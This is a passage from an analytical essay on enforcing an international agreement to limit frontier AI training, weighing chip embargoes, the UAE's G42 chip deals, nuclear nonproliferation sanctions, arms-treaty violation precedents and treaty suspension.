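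The most capable systems take months to train (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). An embargo would delay a training run of that length only slightly. If the violator's computing power would also have doubled each year without the embargo, with every new chip joining the run as it arrived, a run that takes *T* years on the original 30 units would have taken log₂(1 + *T* ln 2) years.

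| Length of the run under embargo | Length without the embargo | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.2 months | 0.8 months |
| 1 year | 9.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 2 years | 15.1 months | 8.9 months |
| 5 years | 25.9 months | 34.1 months |

An embargo that begins on the first day of a six-month training run delays it by less than a month, and in practice a coalition would need some of those six months to detect the violation and agree on a response. An embargo is far more effective against a project that needs more chips than the violator already has. It would therefore work best if an agreement had kept each country's stock of chips small from the start, or if the violating government planned a series of ever larger models.

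The fourth premise holds for a single training run that the violator has enough chips to finish, but it is much weaker for a program that lasts several years. China's counter-sanctions would take effect faster, because factories use up magnets every day and some keep only small stocks. In the first months of a dispute, the sanctioning states would lose production while the violator's data centers ran as before. After several years without new chips, the violator would be far behind, but the coalition would have to last that long.

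## Whether sanctions work only against dependent states

A chip embargo should hurt most where a state has no chip industry of its own. This suggests a broader rule that sanctions for AI violations can change the behavior of peripheral states but not central ones. If so, an AI agreement would bind only the countries least able to build dangerous AI. The rule combines two claims, that peripheral states give in and that central states don't, and either could be true without the other.

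### Why hosting chips is not a chokepoint

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia depend on foreign chips, though the large data centers they host or plan to host can make them look like central states. A host supplies land, electricity and, in the Gulf, money. American companies design the chips, including replacements for those that fail, and Taiwanese factories make them. The operator is often foreign too. One round of American approvals for the UAE covered only American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

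A coalition that stopped buying ASML's lithography machines would have no other supplier, but if it stopped sending chips to a host country, it could install them in another country with spare electricity. This weakens each host's bargaining position, but it also lets a violator that loses one host look for another. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described Malaysia and Thailand as hotspots for smuggling chips to China, and predicted that new controls there would push smugglers to places such as India or Latin America.

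### What G42 gave up for American chips

G42 is an AI holding company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. It used to run data centers on servers from the Chinese company Huawei, and its investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). G42's chief executive promised to phase out Huawei hardware, Fortune (2023) reported, and the company sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. To satisfy the Americans, G42 dismantled Huawei equipment in front of Microsoft officials, L'Orient Today reports.

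Washington then asked for further concessions. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. By February 2026 G42 was building a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its computers. In July the United States moved the UAE to its top export tier, partly in return for support in the war with Iran. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 can now buy advanced chips without a license, but only until about April 2027. G42's executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies to keep access to the chips after that.

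G42's concessions are large, but the UAE gave up little that it valued. Huawei's servers were easy to give up once better American ones were available, and nobody asked the government to abandon an AI model it considered vital. The approvals may also have had other causes. Democrats in Congress have pointed out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of a Trump family cryptocurrency business months before the approvals. An American official rejected the implication, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway.

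### When a host would be too big to cut off

A host gains leverage if other states come to rely on the computers inside its borders. G42 expected its first deliveries to run the initial 200 megawatts of a 1-gigawatt cluster, on a campus that is eventually supposed to reach 5 gigawatts. Belfield thought the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a data center of about 5 gigawatts.

Suppose the coalition has 20 gigawatts of data center capacity outside the UAE, roughly what all American data centers drew on average in 2023, and doubles it every year. If it loses *x* gigawatts in the UAE, it needs log₂(1 + *x*/20) years to regain its previous total capacity.

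| Capacity lost in the UAE | Share of the coalition's total | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 gigawatts (first phase) | 1% | 5 days |
| 1 gigawatt (full cluster) | 5% | 26 days |
| 5 gigawatts (full campus) | 20% | 4 months |
| 20 gigawatts | 50% | 1 year |

On these assumptions, the UAE would need at least 20 gigawatts, four times what it plans, to set the coalition back a full year and count as a central state. But yearly doubling may be too optimistic, because new data centers need electricity as well as chips. According to the Carnegie article, American companies are likely to struggle to find enough power without sites in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. If the coalition's capacity grew by only a quarter each year, replacing the 5-gigawatt campus would take a full year, and the UAE would be close to central.

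Long before that, a host could own enough chips to break an agreement. If each of 35,000 GB300s performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would pass the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours. Stopping further deliveries would not prevent such a run. The coalition would have to deter the host beforehand or rely on a foreign operator to refuse the job.

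### Miller's study of nuclear sanctions

In the 1970s, Congress began passing laws that required penalties for states that sought nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Nicholas Miller (2014) tested whether the threat of sanctions deterred states from doing so. He used a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Once the laws had made the threat credible, states that relied on the United States for trade or security were less likely to start a weapons program, but sanctions did not stop programs already under way.

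Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, according to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller's work. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States. Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, finds that once a program had begun, sanctions worked in 3 of 22 cases, or 14 percent. The low rate fits the selection effect that Drezner described, because the states with the most to lose from sanctions never start a program.

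In *Roundtable XI-9*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) review Miller's book and mostly accept its argument about sanctions. Julia Macdonald notes that exporters of nuclear technology agreed to restrict their sales in the same years, which makes the effect of the American laws hard to isolate. Miller did find a similar pattern, though, after accounting for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Andrew Coe doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions, since a reward for compliance and a penalty for violation change the same calculation. G42's case supports Coe, because the chips served as both reward and penalty.

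Belfield proposes a similar standing threat for AI. States without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips. This might be easier to enforce than the nuclear rules, because each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Like the nuclear laws, the threat would work mainly on governments that had not yet started, and only on those that needed to import chips.

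### South Korea's plutonium plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, a military ruler who already doubted American protection, began a secret nuclear weapons project soon afterward. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, uses declassified documents to trace the resulting dispute. By late 1974 American officials had learned that South Korea was negotiating to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. They calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs.

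South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, partly because Canada had made this a condition of selling it a reactor, but it did not cancel the plant. In September its acting foreign minister refused an American request to cancel, saying that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. A document published by the National Security Archive shows that American officials then proposed a blunter warning that South Korea would lose $249 million in credits for its next nuclear power reactor if it went ahead, and that future nuclear cooperation could suffer. Committees in Congress had already indicated that they would probably block the credits unless South Korea gave up the plant, so the threat did not depend on the president's resolve.

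Other suppliers helped. Canada wanted a say over any reprocessing of fuel from its reactor, and a French official said France would accept a cancellation if its company recovered its costs. The Korea Times (2008) reports that in January 1976 South Korea postponed the purchase indefinitely and signed the Canadian reactor deal.

The United States had almost nothing to lose by making the threat, while South Korea was industrializing fast, imported more than half of its energy and needed American reactors and fuel. But President Ford also promised Park that American troops would stay, which weakened South Korea's original reason for wanting a bomb. The program was also young and easy to abandon. Suspicions about South Korea returned later in the decade.

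The complaint about Japan had some merit. In 1977 the United States objected to a Japanese plutonium plant at Tokai. It had a legal right to intervene, and American suppliers provided about 90 percent of Japan's imported uranium and enrichment services. Yet that September it let the plant run for a two-year trial. It had less reason to suspect Japan of building a bomb, but it also had far more to lose from a quarrel, because Japan was a major trading partner and the Soviet Union was building up its forces nearby. Both allies depended on the United States, but the United States also depended on Japan, which got to keep its plant.

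### Exceptions in both directions

North Korea was one of the most peripheral states in the world economy, and it still built the bomb. In October 2002 the United States confronted it with evidence of a secret uranium program. The agreement that had frozen its plutonium production then collapsed, and it restarted its reactor and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, as 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) recounts. The threat of American sanctions was credible, but North Korea had little American trade to lose, China kept the North Korean economy going, and the country's rulers saw the bomb as a guarantee of their survival.

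American conduct also made compliance less attractive. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that a threat fails if the target expects punishment either way. The United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised North Korea, helped overthrow Libya's leader eight years after he gave up his weapons programs, and reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. G42 faces a much milder version of this problem. If every renewal of G42's chip access brings a new demand, the UAE has a reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve.

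A peripheral state can also be too useful to punish. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear program because it wanted Pakistan's help there. The UAE is a military partner and has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Saudi Arabia has no chokepoint in AI, but it made some of the largest cuts in the 1973 oil embargo and could again withhold oil that other countries need.

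Central states have sometimes given in. The Netherlands stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China because Washington asked, and the United States postponed its blacklist rule under pressure from China's mineral controls. These concessions concerned trade, however, and no central state has yet given up an AI program under sanctions. Even the Dutch might resist a harsher demand. The Carnegie article warns that if the United States cut its allies off from AI chips, the Netherlands and Japan could stop helping with American controls on China, and Washington would have few ways to force them.

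### Three measures instead of one

The target's centrality mainly determines how much sanctions harm the states that impose them (*C* + *R* in the earlier condition), and so whether those states would carry out the threat. Whether the target then gives way depends on the damage to it, *D*, and its gain from the violation, *G*. North Korea faced a credible threat, but its *D* was small and its *G* was enormous. A better test would therefore include how much the target depends on the coalition, how much the coalition depends on the target, and how much the target values the violation.

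The ratings below are rough judgments. They assume that the coalition includes the United States, except where the United States is the target.

| Target | Its dependence on the coalition | The coalition's dependence on it | Value it puts on the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Medium: customers, chipmaking machines | High: refined minerals, magnets | High if it expects AI to decide its rivalry with the United States |
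| United States | Medium: Taiwanese chips, Korean memory, Dutch machines | Very high: chip design, cloud services, dollars, defense | High if it expects AI to decide its rivalry with China |
| Taiwan | Very high: fuel, machines, protection | Very high: leading-edge chips | Low for supplying someone else's project, high for AI to defend itself |
| Netherlands | High: trade, American technology, defense | High: lithography machines | Low: some extra sales |
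| UAE | High: chips, operators, defense | Low in computing, higher in oil and investment | Medium: it wants to be an AI power |
| Small state without chips | High if it trades with members, low if it is isolated | Very low | Usually low, but high if its rulers think their survival depends on it |

The simple rule is most misleading about Taiwan and the Netherlands. Both are central, but each depends heavily on the coalition and would gain little from helping someone else break the agreement, so even a modest threat might be enough. China and the United States are hard to coerce mainly because of the last column, which is also the measure outsiders know least about, because a government's estimate of what AI will bring it is private and can change within months.

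The UAE could also become less dependent on the coalition if Huawei could export enough good AI chips. The United States lost leverage over nuclear programs in a similar way, as its share of the civilian nuclear market declined (Ifri, 2024). A chip embargo would take nothing from a small state without chips, even though that state could still shelter a banned laboratory or a warehouse of smuggled processors. The coalition would have to withhold aid, trade or access to banks instead.

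## Limited sanctions a coalition could afford

A coalition that would never stop all trade with China or the United States could still refuse to sell one kind of machine or to buy one company's software. A limited sanction restricts particular goods, services, companies or people, leaves most trade with the target in place, and ends when the violation ends. One example is a possible G7 ban on sales to two Chinese aircraft makers, which would put little of the G7's own trade at risk. But a sanction that costs the coalition little enough to be credible may have no effect on a training run.

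Three tests can help a coalition choose:

1. **Relative harm.** How much does the measure cost the target, compared with what it costs the coalition?
2. **Retaliation.** Would the target answer by cutting off something critical, such as rare earths?
3. **Effect on the violation.** Does the measure slow or stop the forbidden project, or does it only cost the target money?

Six months is a reasonable deadline for judging the sanctions' effect, since a frontier training run can finish in that time. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), so a violator with spare chips could also open a new site before a slow sanction had any effect.

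The table applies the tests to five measures. The ratings are rough.

| Measure | Harm to target relative to coalition | Risk of severe retaliation | Effect on the project within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold chipmaking tools and servicing | High for China | High | Fewer new chips |
| Bar the violator's AI services | High for American developers, lower for Chinese ones | Medium | Almost none |
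| List laboratories and officials | High, though both sums are small | Low | Some, if the laboratory relies on foreign computers |
| Restrict investment | Varies with who pays for the project | Low to medium | Little |
| Suspend the coalition's own obligations | No trade lost on either side | Low | None, or it speeds up |

### Chipmaking tools and servicing

The US Congress is considering this measure against China in the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), introduced in both houses in April 2026. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill would stop the sale and servicing of equipment that China cannot make itself, such as ASML's immersion machines, and end all foreign technical support for factories run by five Chinese companies.

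These machines need constant servicing, so ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese factories to calibrate them and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Some experts think all the machines would stop within a year without these staff. ChinaTalk doubts it, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could change employers, and unauthorized dealers already sell many of the parts. Chinese companies also make good etching and deposition machines, but they have no replacement for ASML's lithography machines, so the lasting damage from a cutoff would be in lithography.

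Even if the experts' forecast is right, sanctions would not stop a training run in time. If output fell steadily to zero over a year, the factories would still make three-quarters as many chips as usual in the first six months, and the chips already in data centers would keep running. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days, or five of those six months, to adopt matching rules before the United States imposed its own. Parties to an AI agreement could avoid this delay by passing the rules in advance.

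The measure does better on relative harm, at least for the coalition as a whole. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That equals less than 0.02 percent of the combined GDP of the United States, the European Union and Japan, but the loss would fall on a single Dutch company. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) reports that if the bill passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and may consider countermeasures with the EU.

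Much of the Dutch objection is to American control over Dutch exports. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unilateral and "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Netherlands might therefore accept the same restriction under an agreement it had signed, particularly if other members shared ASML's losses.

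China would probably retaliate with mineral controls, as it has against other chip restrictions. ChinaTalk suggests that China might hold back if Congress imposed the measure, because the president could not bargain it away, but concedes that China might impose mineral sanctions whoever passed the act. One precedent it cites is a 1974 law that denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms, supposedly with little backlash, but the Soviet Union responded by abandoning a trade agreement with the United States.

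### AI services

A ban on AI services hurts developers that sell access to their models most, as the leading American companies do. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run without paying them. A ban on those models could hurt the coalition's companies more than the violator. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Members could forbid cloud companies and download sites from hosting the banned models, but could not recall copies that customers already had.

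China could add little to a ban on American models because it has approved none of them for domestic use, though many Chinese researchers reach them through foreign proxies. Other governments might hesitate to ban Chinese models. MacCarthy argues that few countries will want to depend on American models alone now that Washington has shown it could shut them off overnight.

Lost sales might shrink the budget for a later model, but they would not stop a training run whose chips and electricity the developer had already paid for. A government might also keep the forbidden model to itself, so the coalition could ban only the older models that the agreement allowed.

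### Laboratories, officials and investors

In December 2017 the United States punished two Russian companies by adding them to its Entity List for making a cruise missile that it said violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 ban on land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2017), exporters then needed a license to send the companies anything covered by American export rules, and officials would normally refuse it. The bureau gave no warning because the companies could have used the time to stock up or invent new names.

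A coalition could sanction an AI laboratory, the companies that run its data centers and the people in charge. Scher and colleagues think that the researchers critical to frontier AI probably number only in the hundreds, so the coalition could sanction many of them by name. Travel bans and frozen accounts would not stop people from working in their own country, but they might discourage researchers who have family or savings abroad from joining the project. The institute's draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, so that researchers who have second thoughts have somewhere to go.

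Of the five measures, listing is the most likely to disrupt a project within six months, but only if the project depends on computers in member states or is still waiting for chips. A Chinese laboratory that rented servers in Malaysia could lose them in a day if Malaysia cooperated, while one that owned enough chips in China would barely be affected. Listing does little harm to the coalition and gives the target little reason to retaliate severely, unless the listed company is also a major supplier.

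Investment limits work more slowly. They would hurt a company that had to raise money for its next set of chips, but a government can pay for a project it considers vital. American developers could also replace much of their foreign funding with money raised at home.

### Suspending obligations

International law lets the parties to a treaty suspend it in response to a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one state trained a model forbidden by an AI treaty, the others could lift the limits on their own developers until that state stopped.

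This threat could deter a government that would not be deterred by lost trade. Much of the gain from a violation, *G* in the earlier condition, comes from having AI that others lack. If the others would resume training at once, the violator could expect a much smaller lead. Suspension also gives the target little reason to retaliate by restricting trade. But once the violation has begun, suspension does nothing to slow it, and the violator may hurry to stay ahead.

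The institute's draft leaves little room for this response. It does not list suspension among the actions the Executive Council can take, and a party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A state that resumed training without withdrawing would become a violator too. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members could respond to a rival outside the agreement. The shorter period would make a threat to leave more believable, but it would also make leaving for other reasons easier.

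### How governments answered arms-treaty violations

Governments faced a similar choice of responses when the Soviet Union, and later Russia, broke arms treaties. In three well-documented cases, they relied mainly on protest and on using other agreements as leverage.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) draws on a book by two Soviet experts who explained that building at a permitted site in the far north would have been much harder and costlier. Soviet officials said the radar tracked objects in space, but in an internal note from 1986, published by George Washington University, they admitted that the radar contradicted the treaty.

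The United States protested for more than five years. In August 1988 its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* declared that new agreements on strategic and space weapons were impossible while the radar stood, and threatened to declare a material breach. At one point Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In October 1988 Moscow proposed turning the site into an international space research center, as Asia Times recounts. Gorbachev dropped all conditions in September 1989, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported in May 1990 that demolition had begun. The United States had won by withholding a new treaty that Gorbachev wanted while keeping the old one in force.

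It did not use the same lever against the Soviet biological weapons program, which had violated the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975 and had 40 to 50 facilities. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in October 1989 described the program. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to end it, without success. The United States still signed a major treaty on strategic nuclear weapons with Gorbachev that July.

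Leitenberg describes no economic sanctions over the program. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992, and Russia promised access to its military laboratories, but talks on the visits failed in 1996. Aid achieved more, because American and European money for converting the nominally civilian facilities to peaceful work also got foreigners inside them. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

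The United States used economic sanctions over the violation in only one of the three cases, the INF Treaty, and they failed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States raised concerns about the missile with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. It listed the two companies only in December 2017, about a year after Russia had apparently deployed the missile. At the same time, it began research that the treaty allowed on its own missile, and promised to end both measures if Russia complied.

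The Moscow Times (2018) reported that President Trump ordered officials in May 2018 to draft further sanctions, possibly including visa bans on senior Russians. Five months later he announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Both countries suspended it in February 2019, and it ended that August with the Russian missile still in service.

This was a weak test of sanctions because they were small and late, and Russia already faced broader ones over Ukraine. The American defense secretary had also said that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", so the United States had little reason to sacrifice more to reverse it. Another explanation, which Arms Control Wonk calls speculative, is that the radar's location had mainly saved money, whereas Russia's generals had never wanted to give up the missiles.

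### Which violations limited sanctions can stop

Limited sanctions can be worth imposing even when a coalition expects them to fail, because they would harm the coalition less than backing down would. It could repeat them after the next violation, or impose harsher ones if the first had no effect, although each step gives the target time to prepare. Limited sanctions suit violations such as a late declaration or a refused inspection.

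Limited sanctions usually do little harm to either side, so a government that expected a decisive advantage would accept the loss. Finke expects the material penalties for a great power to be minor in any case, and thinks its main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to its reputation. But a good reputation matters most to a state that will continue to need others, and Finke is unsure whether a state with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with states that lack it.

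Limited sanctions are therefore most promising against violations of convenience, in which a government is only saving money or trouble and has little reason to hold firm. The Krasnoyarsk radar was one such violation, and even in that case the Soviet Union took more than six years to give way. A coalition may not know at first which kind of violation it faces, and an early limited sanction can help it find out. If the target holds firm, the violation is probably not one of convenience, but the training run will have continued in the meantime.

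### Restarting the race

Suspending the limits on AI would threaten the violator's lead, but it would also restart the competition that the agreement was meant to stop. If the main danger is that developers lose control of their AI, a second forbidden project increases that danger. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.75 percent, and the pressure to finish first could make both projects less careful.

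Some people in the coalition would welcome a suspension. Arms Control Wonk points out that the end of the INF Treaty freed both the Russian General Staff and the Pentagon to pursue weapons they had given up. AI companies and military planners might likewise be glad to escape the limits. This makes the threat of suspension credible, but it also gives the accused state reason to suspect that the accusation is an excuse. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

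A coalition could instead keep the limits on its own AI and suspend only other obligations. For example, it could stop giving the violator monitoring data about other countries' data centers, or turn away the violator's inspectors. But the violator would then know less about what its rivals were doing, and might speed up its AI development out of fear. Refusing new benefits is safer. Finke envisions members raising the computing limit in stages as AI becomes safer. The coalition could refuse the next increase until the violation ended, much as the United States refused new arms treaties over the Krasnoyarsk radar. This would not influence a government that had already decided to ignore the limit, but it could influence one that had broken a lesser rule and still wanted the agreement to last.
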